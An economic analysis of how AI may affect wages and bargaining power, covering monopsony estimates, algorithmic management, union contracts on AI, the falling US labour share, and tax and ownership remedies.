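If people left as soon as their pay fell a cent below what they added to revenue, no employer could underpay anyone. In practice many stay, which gives the employer monopsony power. The standard formula for the resulting wage is:

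wage = marginal revenue product × e/(1 + e)

The marginal revenue product is what one more worker adds to the employer's revenue. The elasticity of labour supply to the firm, e, is the percentage by which its workforce would eventually grow if it raised pay by 1 percent.

Suppose a firm employs 100 people at $30 an hour and e is 4.54. To attract one more person, it has to raise the wage by about 0.22 percent, or 6.6 cents, and pay the new rate to everybody. The new worker therefore costs about $36.60 an hour, her own $30 plus $6.60 in raises for the others. The firm will hire her only if she adds at least that much, so it stops hiring when it pays workers only 82 percent of what one more would add.

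Economists often estimate e from the separation elasticity, the percentage change in the rate at which workers leave when pay rises by 1 percent. Higher pay also attracts recruits. If that effect is as strong as the effect on departures, e is about twice the separation elasticity, ignoring the minus sign. Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2026), in *The Wage Effects of Generative AI*, estimate an average separation elasticity of −2.27 in American industries that rely heavily on office work, which gives the 4.54 in the example.

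Suppose workers have fewer other jobs to move to and the separation elasticity weakens to −1.8. Then e is 3.6, and pay drops to 78 percent of what a worker adds. Someone who adds $40 an hour would earn $31.30 instead of $32.78. Her pay would be 4.5 percent lower, although she is as productive as before and nobody has lost a job.

### Pay and job moves since ChatGPT

Azar and his co-authors looked for this kind of change in two datasets. The first is a US government survey of pay and employment by occupation and industry from 2018 to 2025. The second, Revelio, draws on online résumés and job advertisements up to June 2026, which let them compare different jobs within the same firm and year. They studied industries such as information, finance and professional services, and adjusted for how well each occupation suits remote work.

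The table compares jobs at the 90th percentile of AI exposure with jobs at the 10th, relative to the difference between them in 2022.

| Outcome | Change in the more exposed jobs | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Median hourly pay (government survey) | −4.9% | 2025 |
| Pay in job advertisements | −8.7% | 2026 |
| Starting pay in new positions | −10.8% | 2026 |
| Workers leaving their employer each year | −3.0 percentage points | Average since 2023 |
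| Workers moving directly to another job | −2.8 percentage points | Average since 2023 |
| Workers leaving without a new job within 90 days | −0.2 points (could be chance) | Average since 2023 |

The fall in job moves is large relative to the rate before ChatGPT, when only about one worker in ten made such a move each year. Changing employers is one of the main ways people get a raise.

Starting pay fell by 7.5 percent in junior positions and 3.2 percent in mid-level ones, with no clear change in senior ones. The employment studies mostly found harm to young people, but starting pay in junior positions fell for every age group, including workers over 40.

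Azar and colleagues found no statistically detectable change in employment, but their result does not rule out a large fall. Their central estimate, averaged over 2023 to 2025, implies that employment fell by about 11 percent in the more exposed jobs, with a margin of error running from a fall of 28 percent to a rise of 10 percent. Pay may have fallen without job losses, but these data can't establish that.

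Like the employment comparisons, all the pay figures are relative, so pay in exposed jobs may have risen, but more slowly than in other jobs. The largest figure also relies on wages predicted by Revelio, which uses job advertisements, salary websites, visa applications and a government survey to estimate what recruits earn. Its model could exaggerate or miss a recent change. Advertised wages avoid this problem and still show a large fall, though recruits may not receive what the advertisement offered.

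The result from the government survey depends heavily on how the researchers weight occupations to make more and less exposed jobs comparable. The average gap since ChatGPT's release is 4.6 percent with their preferred weights and about 1.3 percent without them, though even the smaller gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

Other evidence is mixed. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The betrayal behind the data-center backlash*, reports that economists at the investment firm Apollo also found slower pay growth without a significant change in employment. After 2023, real wages grew 6.7 percentage points less in occupations with high use of Claude than in those with low use, though only 11 of the 321 occupations counted as highly exposed. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) found that pay in exposed occupations was already growing more slowly between 2015 and 2019, before generative AI,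 and that the further slowdown up to 2023 could have been due to chance. Azar and his co-authors see no such divergence in pay between 2018 and 2022, and their data extend much later.

### Employers' power or weaker demand?

Lower pay could mean that employers have gained power or that AI has made some people's work less valuable. To distinguish between the two, Azar and his co-authors estimated how strongly pay affected workers' decisions to leave, both before and after ChatGPT's release. The last two columns are calculated from their estimates using the monopsony formula.

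| Workers | Separation elasticity before | Separation elasticity after | Pay as a share of product before | Pay as a share of product after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least exposed fifth | −1.87 | −1.36 | 79% | 73% |
| Most exposed fifth | −5.16 | −2.95 | 91% | 85% |

Workers in both the most exposed fifth and the least exposed fifth became less likely to leave over low pay, which means employers could underpay them more easily. By the researchers' measure, the gap between what workers add and what they earn grew by 75 percent for the most exposed fifth and 38 percent for the least exposed. But the most exposed workers started with a much smaller gap, so the formula implies a pay cut of about 6 percent for them and about 7 percent for the least exposed. Growing monopsony power, measured this way, therefore can't explain why pay fell in exposed jobs relative to other jobs.

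Employers seem to have gained power over both groups, so at least part of the cause is probably not specific to AI. Hiring has been slow in general, and Lichtenberg quotes a J.P. Morgan strategist who thinks workers "may be finding it unusually hard" to move to better-paid jobs.

Azar and colleagues treat their calculation as an illustration and say AI need not have independently increased employers' power. It may have reduced demand for certain tasks or made employers more selective, and either would leave workers with fewer offers. The explanation matters because an employer who underpays workers can afford to pay them more, but one whose workers now add less value may not be able to.

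### Why other studies find little change in pay

An employer can offer new hires less without cutting any current worker's wage. If a firm replaces 15 percent of its staff each year and pays the new hires 10 percent less, its average pay falls by only 1.5 percent in the first year. Studies of all workers will therefore miss much of an early change in starting pay.

That doesn't fully explain the disagreement with the ADP payroll records, in which even the starting pay of young new hires had no obvious relation to AI exposure. The payroll figures leave out bonuses and shares, and Revelio's figures are partly predictions, so neither source is conclusive.

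The Danish study compared chatbot users with other people in the same occupations, so it would miss a fall in pay that affected both. Its data also stop in 2024, which may be too early. By the American estimates, the gap in starting pay was only about 4 percent that year and more than twice as large by 2026.

How wages are set may also matter. Collective agreements cover most Danish employees, whereas unions represented only 11.2 percent of American workers in 2025, according to Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026). Such agreements could slow a fall in pay, although many leave individual salaries to be negotiated at the workplace. Neither study tests this explanation.

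### Software that supervises workers

Employers can also use AI to gain power directly. *Algorithmic management in the workplace*, an OECD study, defines algorithmic management as the use of software to fully or partly automate tasks that human managers traditionally did. These tasks include monitoring people, assigning their work and setting their pay.

The broadest evidence on monitoring and the pace of work comes from a survey of workers in all 27 European Union countries. Mariscal De Gante Martin and Villani (2026), in *Algorithmic management and working conditions in Europe*, found that people under algorithmic management had less autonomy, were less able to take breaks and reported more stress. The link to lower autonomy and more intense work was strongest where software directed how people did their tasks or how fast they worked. The survey can't show that the software caused these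 differences, because employers may be more likely to introduce it in jobs that were already stressful. The results also varied widely between countries, which national rules or management customs may explain.

Monitoring may also help an employer replace the workers it monitors. In an online experiment in *Labor as Capital*, workers who learned that surveillance data might train AI became less willing to document their work and said they would be more likely to evade monitoring. They strongly supported letting individuals own their work data, but in the paper's model, individual ownership could backfire. Suppose ten people do the same job and a recording of any one of them is enough to train a replacement. If one worker sells her recording for $1,000, all ten lose bargaining power. Each has reason to sell before somebody else does, so the buyer can pay very little.

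### Setting pay one worker at a time

The monopsony formula assumes that a firm pays everyone in a job the same wage. Software that predicts the lowest wage each person will accept could let the firm pay them different wages. Suppose three people could each add $40 an hour to a firm's revenue, and the least they would accept is $20, $28 and $35. If the firm must pay a single wage, it profits most by offering $28 and hiring the first two, which earns it $24 an hour. If it can pay each person her minimum, it hires all three and makes $37 an hour. The third person gets a job, but the first earns $8 an hour less than under the single wage, and all three earn only the least they would accept.

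The best measurements of pay set by software are of Uber drivers. Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, analysed 1.5 million trips by 258 British drivers before and after Uber introduced dynamic pricing. Pay fell and became less predictable, inequality between drivers grew, and Uber kept a larger share of fares. Average pay before costs such as fuel and insurance fell from £22.20 to £19.06 an hour, about 14 percent, according to Workplace Journal's *Uber drivers face more unpaid hours under dynamic pay system study reveals* (2025).

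Drivers also spent more time waiting for jobs. Software that allocates work can therefore lower hourly earnings without cutting the rate for each trip. This is the closest measured evidence here on scheduling, but Uber drivers choose when to log on, so it is weak evidence about software that sets shifts in shops or warehouses. The drivers may not be typical, and because the comparison is over time, the change could have other causes, such as more drivers competing for the same passengers.

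It is unclear how far this kind of pay has spread beyond gig work. Equitable Growth's *How artificial intelligence uncouples hard work from fair wages* reviewed 500 companies that sell AI for managing workers and judged 20 of them highly likely to enable "surveillance pay", in which software uses data about workers to set what they earn. Because the review covered companies that sell these tools, it does not show how many employers use them to set wages.

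Workers may also resist less when software cuts their pay. *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025) describes an experiment with 382 workers in which an AI manager cut pay by 40 percent. The workers became no less motivated and did not feel less fairly treated, though they might have reacted differently if they had needed the money for rent.

### The threat of replacement

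The monopsony formula includes the worker's alternatives but not the employer's, such as the $28 machine in the earlier wage example. *Automation, Bargaining Power, and Labor Market Fluctuations* (Leduc and Liu, 2024) adds the threat of automation to a model of the whole economy. In the model, firms are more willing to automate during a boom, when workers would normally win their largest raises, and this willingness holds wages down. If this is right, low unemployment protects workers less than the Economic Policy Institute hopes.

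Actual wages provide some evidence of the effect. *Automation Threat and Wage Bargaining* (Arnoud, 2019) found that American workers earn less in jobs that machines could do, even where employers have not automated them. The effect was larger where unions were stronger.

In Germany, by contrast, workers threatened by automation did worse where unions were weak. *Automation Threat and Labor Market Power* (Byambasuren, 2025) estimated that workers at an average German manufacturer received 79 cents of each extra euro they brought in. The average was about 71 cents in the tenth of firms with the lowest union coverage and 85 cents in the rest. The study also examined regions whose industries were more exposed to robots, predicting each region's exposure from robot use in other rich European countries to avoid mistaking local conditions for an effect of robots. Greater exposure increased employers'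 power over people doing routine work in parts of East Germany with weaker unions.

The two results may be compatible. A strong American union may have raised pay well above what its members could earn elsewhere, giving them more to lose from a threat to automate. German unions usually negotiate for a whole industry in a region, which may make it harder for one employer to use the threat to hold down wages. The results are also not directly comparable, because one study measures wages and the other measures the gap between pay and the value of what workers produce. Both show that the threat of automation can weaken workers, but they use data from before ChatGPT, so they don't show how much AI has done so.

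Threats can also push workers to organise. Golin and Rauh told American workers about their risk of losing their jobs to automation. The workers became more likely to say they would join a union, but no more likely to plan to retrain or change occupation.

### Data labellers and the companies that buy their work

Data labellers tag images or grade AI systems' answers to help train those systems. Their bargaining power depends partly on how many companies buy this work. If only a few do, and a labeller would lose her ratings by changing platform, she may accept a pay cut and stay. Under the monopsony formula, she would be paid half of the value she adds if e were 1, compared with 82 percent in the earlier example.

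That figure is hypothetical, and good evidence on labellers' position is scarce. The closest broad survey, reported in WageIndicator's *Algorithmic control shapes platform work* (2026), covers Europeans who do professional work through online platforms. Three-quarters reported constant time tracking, two-thirds said the platform monitored their communications, and half were under screen surveillance. These workers seem to have little control over their conditions, but the figures don't measure what share of the value they create goes to them.

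Low pay would not prove monopsony power either, because a task that adds little to revenue pays badly even when many companies compete for workers to do it. A better test would be to offer workers different rates for the same labelling task and count how many turn down the lower one. If almost nobody did, the company would have a great deal of power over pay.

### What unions have won

Some unions have limited how employers use AI. The president of the NewsGuild, an American journalists' union, told Axios that it has between 85 and 90 contracts with explicit AI terms. At ZeniMax, a video game company owned by Microsoft, the contract requires AI to support workers instead of replacing them, and managers must negotiate before introducing new tools. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA won a ban on replacing actors with AI replicas without the actors' consent. Its 2026 agreement tightened the protections,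 according to the law firm Jackson Lewis.

The clearest recorded case of a union enforcing such terms is at Politico. Its journalists' 2024 contract required 60 days' notice of new AI tools, bargaining over them, and human oversight. The company nevertheless introduced one tool that published live summaries of political events and another that wrote policy reports for subscribers. Both made serious errors. The union filed grievances in August 2024, and an arbitrator ruled in its favour in November 2025. After further talks, Politico agreed to shut down the report-writing tool and not to revive the summaries, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*. *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published 'glaring errors'* (Ponsford, 2025) also reported the ruling.

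The journalists won, but enforcing the contract took more than a year. The arbitrator based the decision partly on the tools' poor quality, writing that AI as Politico used it "cannot yet rival the hallmarks of human output". That argument would not apply to an accurate tool, although the company would still have to give notice and bargain.

The main change that the employment studies found was slower hiring, which a promise not to lay people off because of AI would not prevent. According to the teachers' union NEA, the contract at The New Republic bars the magazine from laying off union workers or lowering their pay because of AI, and also from using AI to fill vacant positions. The vacancy clause protects jobs that nobody currently holds, including those that young recruits would otherwise miss out on.

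The health care company Kaiser Permanente has tried to involve workers before it chooses AI tools. *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* (Kochan, Kelly and Minster, 2026) describes the company's 2025 agreement with an alliance of unions, which covers about 62,000 employees. A task force with five members from each side will review large AI projects, and more than 3,500 existing teams of staff and managers can propose uses for AI. The unions wanted a say from the moment managers identified a problem that AI might solve. Managers worried about confidentiality and about how to involve unions that early in a company where many departments choose their own technology. The agreement commits both sides to early involvement but leaves the task force to work out how.

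The task force can recommend changes, but the agreement does not give it a general veto over AI. There are no results yet on pay, jobs or patient care. Before the negotiations, Kochan had also advised both sides on how to involve workers, so he is not an independent observer. Few American employers could easily copy the arrangement, because it builds on a partnership with unions that is almost 30 years old.

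Azar and colleagues found the largest falls in starting pay in the information industry, followed by finance. Most workers in these industries have no union to negotiate such terms. Axios reports that unions represent 1.1 percent of American finance workers and 4.4 percent of people in computer occupations.

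## Whether income is moving from workers to owners

If workers lose bargaining power, owners should in time receive more of what firms produce. Workers' share of American business output is at its lowest level on record, so income has been shifting towards owners. It is far less clear that AI has caused much of this shift.

### What the American figures measure

The two main American measures of workers' share of income count different things. The Bureau of Labor Statistics divides the pay of everyone who works in businesses outside farming by the output of those businesses, and its figure for the third quarter of 2026 was 53.0 percent. The other measure divides employees' pay and benefits by gross domestic income, which is all the income generated by production in the country. It fell to 49.6 percent in the same quarter, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income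 falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), which attributes the figure to the Commerce Department. That puts 2026 on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

The Bureau's figure covers only about 76 percent of GDP, though news reports often describe it as a share of GDP or of national income. It leaves out governments, nonprofit organisations and owner-occupied housing. It includes an estimate of what self-employed people earn from their work, based on the assumption that an hour of their time is worth the same as an employee's. Suppose a self-employed plumber works 2,000 hours a year and makes $120,000, while employees cost $45 an hour. The Bureau would count $90,000 as pay for her work and the other $30,000 as income from capital.

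The gross domestic income series would count none of the plumber's income as employees' pay. If a delivery company turned its drivers into independent contractors, the series would fall even if the drivers earned as much as before.

Small changes in the labor share between quarters mean little because the figures are revised. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first put the second quarter of 2026 at 52.9 percent and then at 52.8 percent, both record lows. It now lists the third quarter's 53.0 percent as the record low, so it must have revised the second quarter upwards. The change over a year is more informative: the share fell by 1.6 percent, or almost one percentage point, according to the Bureau's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026).

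Nordqvist (2026) points out in *U.S. businesses produced more per hour* that the 47 percent workers do not receive includes depreciation, interest, rent and taxes on production as well as profit. Depreciation matters especially for AI because chips lose their value quickly. Suppose a firm produces $100 million of output, pays its workers $55 million and spends $10 million replacing worn-out equipment. That leaves $35 million for lenders, the government and shareholders. The firm then buys computers that last only a few years. Output rises to $110 million and replacement costs rise to $20 million, while pay stays the same. The labour share falls from 55 to 50 percent, but the owners gain nothing because the amount left over is still $35 million.

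Corporate profits have grown. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that profits per unit of output at American corporations outside finance were 17.8 percent higher in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. *‘I don’t think there’s a floor’* (Roytburg, 2026) puts corporate margins at a record 14.9 percent of GDP.

Whether workers are better off with their smaller share depends on how one measures pay. Average hourly compensation rose 1.0 percent after inflation in the year to the third quarter. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Cost Index* (2026), which holds the mix of jobs fixed, shows private-sector wages falling 0.6 percent after inflation in the year to September. The first measure includes benefits, which grew faster than wages. It also rises when employers hire fewer low-paid beginners, even if nobody gets a raise.

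### Most of the fall came before generative AI

Workers received 63.9 percent of business output in early 2000, according to the newsletter Popular Information (2026). The Federal Reserve governor Barr says the share stayed between 60 and 65 percent after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001, as EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) reports. (Other accounts date the decline from the 1980s.)

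| Period | Labour share of business output |
|---|---|
| First quarter of 2000 | 63.9% |
| 2017 | About 56.5% |
| First quarter of 2024 | About 54.7% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 53.0% |

The two middle figures are rough calculations from the Bureau's indexes of labour costs and prices, and the first comes from an older edition of the series, but they are good enough to show the timing. About two-thirds of the fall had happened by 2017, five years before ChatGPT was released, and more than four-fifths by early 2024, little more than a year after its release. If workers received 63.9 percent of today's output, they would have roughly $2.5 trillion more a year.

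Over the past year the labour share has fallen about twice as fast as its average since 2000, so AI could have begun to contribute, but much of the recent drop seems to have come from rising prices instead. The labour share equals what firms pay workers for each unit of output, divided by the price of that unit. In the second quarter of 2026, pay per unit rose at an annual rate of 1.3 percent, while prices rose at 7.0 percent. The share fell from 53.7 to 52.9 percent, by the Bureau's first estimate. If prices had risen at an annual rate of 2 percent, it would have fallen by only about 0.1 points. Gregory Daco, the EY-Parthenon economist, attributes that period's inflation to oil.

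The third quarter of 2026 looks more like what critics of AI expect. Productivity rose at an annual rate of 3.6 percent while pay per unit of output fell at a rate of 0.7 percent, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Pay did not keep up with what workers produced each hour. But productivity growth varies widely between quarters. Its annual rate was 5.2 percent in the third quarter of 2025 and 0.8 percent in the first quarter of 2026.

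Over a longer period, productivity shows no sign of an AI boom. It grew 2.1 percent a year between late 2019 and mid-2026, the same as its average since 1947. Daco attributes the recent gains to a decade of ordinary automation, investment, and slower hiring by companies that took on too many people after the pandemic.

### Rival explanations for the fall

Labour's share of income has also fallen outside the United States, according to cross-country research that the Richmond Fed describes. Causes specific to the United States, such as its labour laws, therefore cannot fully explain the decline. Comparing the level of the share between countries is harder, because the result depends on how each country treats housing and the self-employed.

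According to EconoTimes, Barr says research points to three causes: technology that reduces demand for workers, industries with fewer competitors, and weaker bargaining power. Companies that face little competition can raise prices without raising pay. If a product takes $60 of labour and sells for $100, workers get 60 percent of the price. If the company raises the price to $110 without changing the work or the wage, workers get 54.5 percent.

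Workers' share of national income can also fall without any company changing the share it pays its own workers. Suppose one firm pays 70 percent of its output to workers and an equally large rival pays 40 percent. If the rival grows until it produces three-quarters of the total, the average share drops from 55 percent to 47.5 percent. Daco expects new technology to produce this kind of "winner-takes-all" economy. The rival may have grown because it had better machines, so it is hard to separate the effects of market power from those of technology.

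Globalisation fits well with the start of the decline in workers' share of income. GDN Online lists it among the main causes, along with weaker unions. China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001, and many American manufacturing workers lost their jobs to competition from its factories. Globalisation is a less obvious reason for the share to fall faster after the pandemic, as Barr says it did.

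Unions had been shrinking for decades before 2001, while the labour share held fairly steady. Their decline can't by itself explain why the share fell when it did, but it may have left workers less able to resist other pressures. Over the year to September 2026, the cost of pay and benefits rose by 4.3 percent for union workers and 3.3 percent for others. This is consistent with unions protecting their members, but union contracts last several years, so some of these raises may be making up for earlier inflation.

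Labour policy has also changed while AI has been spreading. Popular Information reports that the federal board that runs union elections could not issue decisions for nearly a year because it had too few members. The board oversaw 1,498 elections in 2025, 30 percent fewer than the year before. Anyone who attributes the most recent fall in the labour share to AI has to account for these changes.

Housing explains less of the fall in workers' share of income than it might seem to. National accounts treat homeowners as paying rent to themselves and count that rent as income, though almost none of it goes to wages. When this rent grows quickly, it lowers workers' share of gross domestic income. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics excludes owner-occupied housing from its measure of workers' share, which has still fallen to a record low.

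The measured labour share depends partly on how income is classified. If an owner who manages her own company takes $200,000 as profit instead of salary, the labour share falls, although she does the same work for the same money. Barr says changes in how statisticians assign income to labour and capital explain part of the decline, but the downward trend remains after adjusting for them.

The remaining explanation is older kinds of automation. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that machines took over work twice as fast as new tasks replaced it between 1987 and 2017. If they are right, the critics have good reason to think technology can move income to owners, but the technology that caused most of the shift was not AI.

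### Twenty-nine cents of every dollar

The economists Makridis and Johnston tried to measure how the gains from AI divide between workers and owners. They used records covering more than 95 percent of American employers from 2017 to 2024. They scored each industry in each state by how much of its employees' pre-pandemic work AI could do. The Texas oil industry, for instance, employs a different mix of programmers and bid writers from Oklahoma's, so AI should affect it differently. Makridis and Johnston then compared how these state industries changed, after allowing for anything that affected a whole state or a whole industry in a given year.

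Industries more exposed to AI tended to grow more. By 2024, an increase in exposure of one standard deviation (a measure of how widely the industries' scores differ) was associated with about 10 percent more output, 3.9 percent more employment and a 4.8 percent larger wage bill.

Makridis and Johnston assume that workers start with about 60 percent of output. If output rises from $100 to $110, the wage bill rises from $60 to $62.88, so workers get $2.88 of the extra $10:

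0.6 × 4.8/10 = 0.288

Workers received about 29 cents of every extra dollar, roughly half of what they would have received if they had kept their original share. Most of that went to additional workers rather than raises. In this example, output per worker rose by about 6 percent, while pay per worker rose by just under 1 percent.

Makridis and Johnston also write that the labour share fell by five percentage points. By their own numbers, it fell by 2.8 points, from 60 percent to 57.2 percent ($62.88 of $110). They may have confused percentage points with percent, since 2.8 is about 5 percent of 60. They also describe the remaining 71 cents as profit, although it could include the cost of replacing equipment.

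The effects depended on whether AI needed a person to work with it. In industries where it mostly did, employment rose by about 4 percent and wages grew too. In industries where AI could work alone, employment showed no clear change and total wages fell slightly. Job gains were concentrated in states where workers had changed jobs often before AI arrived. Makridis and Johnston conclude that workers benefit when they can move to new employers, which fits the idea that better alternatives give them more bargaining power.

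### Why a start in 2021 is suspicious

These effects began in 2021, but OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until November 2022. Makridis and Johnston reply that companies already had access to other tools, including GitHub Copilot for programmers and Jasper for marketing. They add that venture capital investment in AI start-ups rose by 139 percent in 2021.

The amount invested in AI reflects investors' hopes rather than how much employees used it. GitHub did not open Copilot to the general public until June 2022. Even a very good tool adds little to an industry's output while few workers have it. If 2 percent of workers had one and each doubled their output, the industry's output would rise by only 2 percent.

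The pandemic could also explain the result. AI can do a lot of office work, which is also the work people can most easily do from home. For example, a state where oil companies have their headquarters will score higher for AI exposure than one where they mainly drill. If headquarters grew faster than drilling sites as the economy reopened, the result would look like an effect of AI. Allowing for changes in the whole oil industry and the whole state would not remove this difference.

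Makridis and Johnston may have picked up part of a boom from early in the pandemic, when ADP payroll data show that young people's employment surged in the jobs most exposed to AI. They could test this by adjusting for remote work and checking whether the industries that adopted AI tools first were also the first to change.

### Which owners gain

Suppose a firm sells $100 million of services and buys $20 million of supplies, so its own output is $80 million, of which it pays its workers $48 million and keeps $32 million. It then replaces staff who cost $10 million with an AI subscription that costs $6 million, and now keeps $36 million. If the AI company and its suppliers pay $2 million of the subscription to their own workers, they have $4 million left for other costs and profit. Workers as a whole have lost $8 million, and $4 million of that has gone to the firm that uses AI.

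How the owners' share of income is divided depends on which companies can charge high prices. AI laboratories pay cloud companies for computing, and cloud companies buy chips. Chip makers are safest because customers pay for chips before anyone knows whether AI will be profitable, whereas a cloud company must rent out its data centres for years to recover their cost. The leading laboratories still lose money on their operations, so their investors are subsidising customers and suppliers.

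Those investors can still get richer if their share prices rise. The labour share does not capture this, because national accounts do not count a rise in share prices as income. It may therefore miss much of what owners have gained from AI so far. These gains are also less secure than profits, since share prices can fall.

Some of the income goes abroad. Roytburg reports that net American imports of large computers, the category that includes AI servers, reached an annual rate of $450 billion in the summer of 2026, up from about $50 billion a year through 2023. Statisticians count an imported server as investment but subtract the same amount as an import, so it adds nothing to American GDP. The wages and profits from making it go to the country that made it, although an American company that designed the chips may also profit.

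Butterick warns that firms that use AI may not keep their gains for long, because competitors can buy the same tools and cut prices. Daco says something similar happened in the 1990s, when a few technology companies profited first, cheaper software then spread through the economy, and wages grew afterward. He says AI may not follow the same timetable. For now, he thinks large firms are gaining while smaller ones struggle with higher costs and interest rates. Makridis and Johnston also leave open whether owners' large share of the gains will last.

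### Who owns the shares

Most Americans own too little for higher profits to make up for lower pay. Barr's November 2026 speech, as reported by EconoTimes, drew on the Federal Reserve's 2025 survey of household finances.

| Households, by wealth | Share of American wealth |
|---|---|
| Richest 0.1% | About one-sixth |
| Richest 1% | About one-third |
| Richest 10% | Nearly three-quarters |
| Poorest 50% | About 2% |

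Barr also estimates that the 400 richest people held about 4 percent of all wealth, up from 3 percent in 2022, though he calls this a rough calculation.

The 40 percent of American households just below the richest tenth hold only 17 percent of publicly traded shares by value. The poorest half have so little wealth of any kind that nearly all of the other 83 percent must belong to the richest tenth. If American households received an extra $100 in dividends, about $80 would go to the richest tenth, $17 to the next 40 percent, and a few dollars at most to the bottom half.

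A household in the middle of the wealth distribution has $215,000, while one that only just belongs to the richest 1 percent has $16.3 million. If AI raised the annual return on all wealth by one percentage point, the first would gain $2,150 a year and the second $163,000. If the middle household earned $80,000 and lost 3 percent of its pay, it would lose $2,400, more than it gained. Its gain would probably be less than $2,150, since much of its wealth is likely to be in its home, and Barr says house values have grown more slowly than the value of businesses.

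Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, builds this into a model of the whole economy. Automation creates extra income for its owners, and households receive it in proportion to their wealth. The return they earn is:

R = r + θΠ/K

Here r is the ordinary return on capital, Π is the extra income from automation, K is total capital, and θ is the fraction of the extra income that domestic households own. If r is 6 percent, K is $100 and Π is $5, households earn 11 percent on their capital when they own all of the extra income and 8.5 percent when they own half. A poorly paid worker with a lot of savings could gain from automation, while one with no savings would receive none of this income.

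In Bayraktar's pessimistic scenario, automation leaves households consuming less than they would have without it, while in the optimistic one it raises both output and consumption. Ownership is broader in the optimistic scenario, but automation also raises productivity more, replaces fewer low-skilled workers and makes less existing equipment obsolete, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ownership. Bayraktar places the United States near the boundary between the two scenarios and describes the pessimistic one as a stress test, not a central estimate.

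### What would show AI's own effect

The most useful evidence would come from firms that adopted AI at different times. Researchers would need each firm's output, payroll, depreciation and spending on AI before and after adoption. If AI is moving income from workers to owners, the labour share should fall after a firm adopts it, and fall most where AI works without a person. The share should also fall when depreciation is subtracted from output, since otherwise the firm may only be replacing its equipment more often.

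If market power were causing the labour share to fall instead, prices would rise relative to costs, including at firms that barely used AI. If globalisation were the cause, the labour share would fall most in industries that compete with imports. The large drop in the second quarter of 2026 would be easier to interpret if researchers separated oil producers from other companies, because a rise in the oil price increases oil producers' income even if they don't change how they use workers.

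Researchers would also have to trace the money paid to AI suppliers. In the subscription example, the labour share fell from 60 to about 51 percent at the firm that bought AI, and to 50 percent when the AI company and its suppliers were included. The difference could be larger if the suppliers charged more and employed few people.

Comparing firms would still miss the effect of business moving from one firm to another. Suppose a company with few workers uses AI to win customers from a rival that employs many. The labour share might not change at either company, but the national share would fall because more of the country's output would come from the company with few workers. Statisticians could detect this by dividing the change in the national share into changes within firms and shifts of business between them, and then comparing industries that use AI heavily with those that don't.

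## Which remedies serve both concerns and which set them at odds

Governments may have to act before economists know how much AI has contributed to the fall in the labour share. A remedy that satisfied both camps would give workers income or power and make a catastrophe less likely. Few proposals do both, and some ease one problem by making the other worse.

### A say over AI at work

*Strike while AI is hot*, from the British think tank IPPR, proposes giving workers more control. Employers would have to tell their staff how they use AI, and consult or even negotiate with them before introducing it. Unions would gain new bargaining rights, and workers would sit on company boards. For people who change jobs often or have no union, IPPR proposes "portable benefits". An automatic levy would pay into a shared fund, and each worker could spend their share on union membership, training or legal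 help.

The duty to negotiate would strengthen workers' bargaining power most. In the earlier wage example, the worker's pay fell from $30 to $24 an hour because her employer could buy a machine for $28. If the employer needed her union's agreement before using the machine, the threat to replace her would be much weaker in pay talks. A duty to consult would leave that threat almost intact, since the employer could consult the union and then buy the machine anyway. Some union contracts already contain such rights, but they cover few of the office workers whose tasks AI can do.

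These rights would do little about catastrophic risk, because they apply mainly to companies that use AI, while the companies that build it make the most dangerous decisions. Nurses could reject an unreliable diagnostic tool but would have no say over whether a developer trains a system that could help someone design a pathogen. Workers on the boards of AI developers would be closer to those decisions. Several employees of leading AI companies have endorsed a ban on superintelligence, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), so some workers on these boards might vote for caution. But employees who own shares in their company would also have a reason to favor faster development.

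### Taxes and who really pays them

Taxes on AI could fund almost any kind of help for workers. But the company that pays the tax may not bear the cost, because it may be able to raise its prices. Economists call this the problem of incidence.

Suppose a government charges $4 for every hour that the $28 machine works. If the seller adds the tax to the price, the machine costs $32 an hour and an even split gives the worker $26 instead of $24. If the seller has to absorb the tax, the worker's wage stays at $24 and the seller's owners pay. But the same tax would lower the wage of the worker whose tool made her more productive. Her employer could pay her at most $56 instead of $60, so an even split would give her $38 instead of $40.

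A tax on profits mostly avoids this problem, because a company's most profitable price is usually the same before and after the tax. But because the machine then stays as cheap as before, the tax does nothing directly for workers' bargaining power.

Profit taxes may also raise too little when workers first need help. In Jackson and Kanik's model of an AI monopoly, the company's profits at first grow more slowly than the losses of the workers AI replaces, so a profit tax cannot fully compensate them. Until profits are large enough, the government must also tax people whose pay AI raises, such as the engineers who build it. Some real companies look like the early stage of this model. Elon Musk's xAI, for example, lost $6.4 billion from operations in 2025 on revenue of $3.2 billion (Fortune, 2026), so it had no operating profit to tax.

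How high taxes must go depends on the government's aim. Suppose workers whom AI can replace earned $50 billion before AI arrived. If their pay falls to $35 billion while those who gain from AI earn $150 billion, a 10 percent tax on the second group covers the loss. If the workers' pay later falls to $30 billion but the second group earns $400 billion, 5 percent is enough. Jackson and Kanik find that if the aim is only to restore workers' old standard of living, the tax rate rises and then falls. If the aim is to give everyone an equal share of the growth, the rate has to keep rising. They assume that taxing wages does not discourage work and that building AI always requires people, so their results are a poor guide to full automation.

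Growiec and colleagues compare policies for that more extreme case. One is universal basic capital, which gives everyone a claim to part of the income from capital. People could not sell their claims, or ownership would soon become concentrated again. Another is a token tax, a charge on the use of AI models (tokens are the small pieces of text that the models process).

| Policy | What it changes | Effect while some essential work needs people | Effect once AI can do all essential work |
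|---|---|---|---|
| Capital tax that funds cash payments | Income after tax | Lowers income inequality | Lowers income inequality, but owners keep their capital |
| Universal basic capital | Who owns capital | Lowers inequality of wealth and income | Largely determines who gets what |
| Token tax that funds cash payments | Income from AI software | Lowers inequality at first, then fades | Eventually raises almost nothing relative to output |

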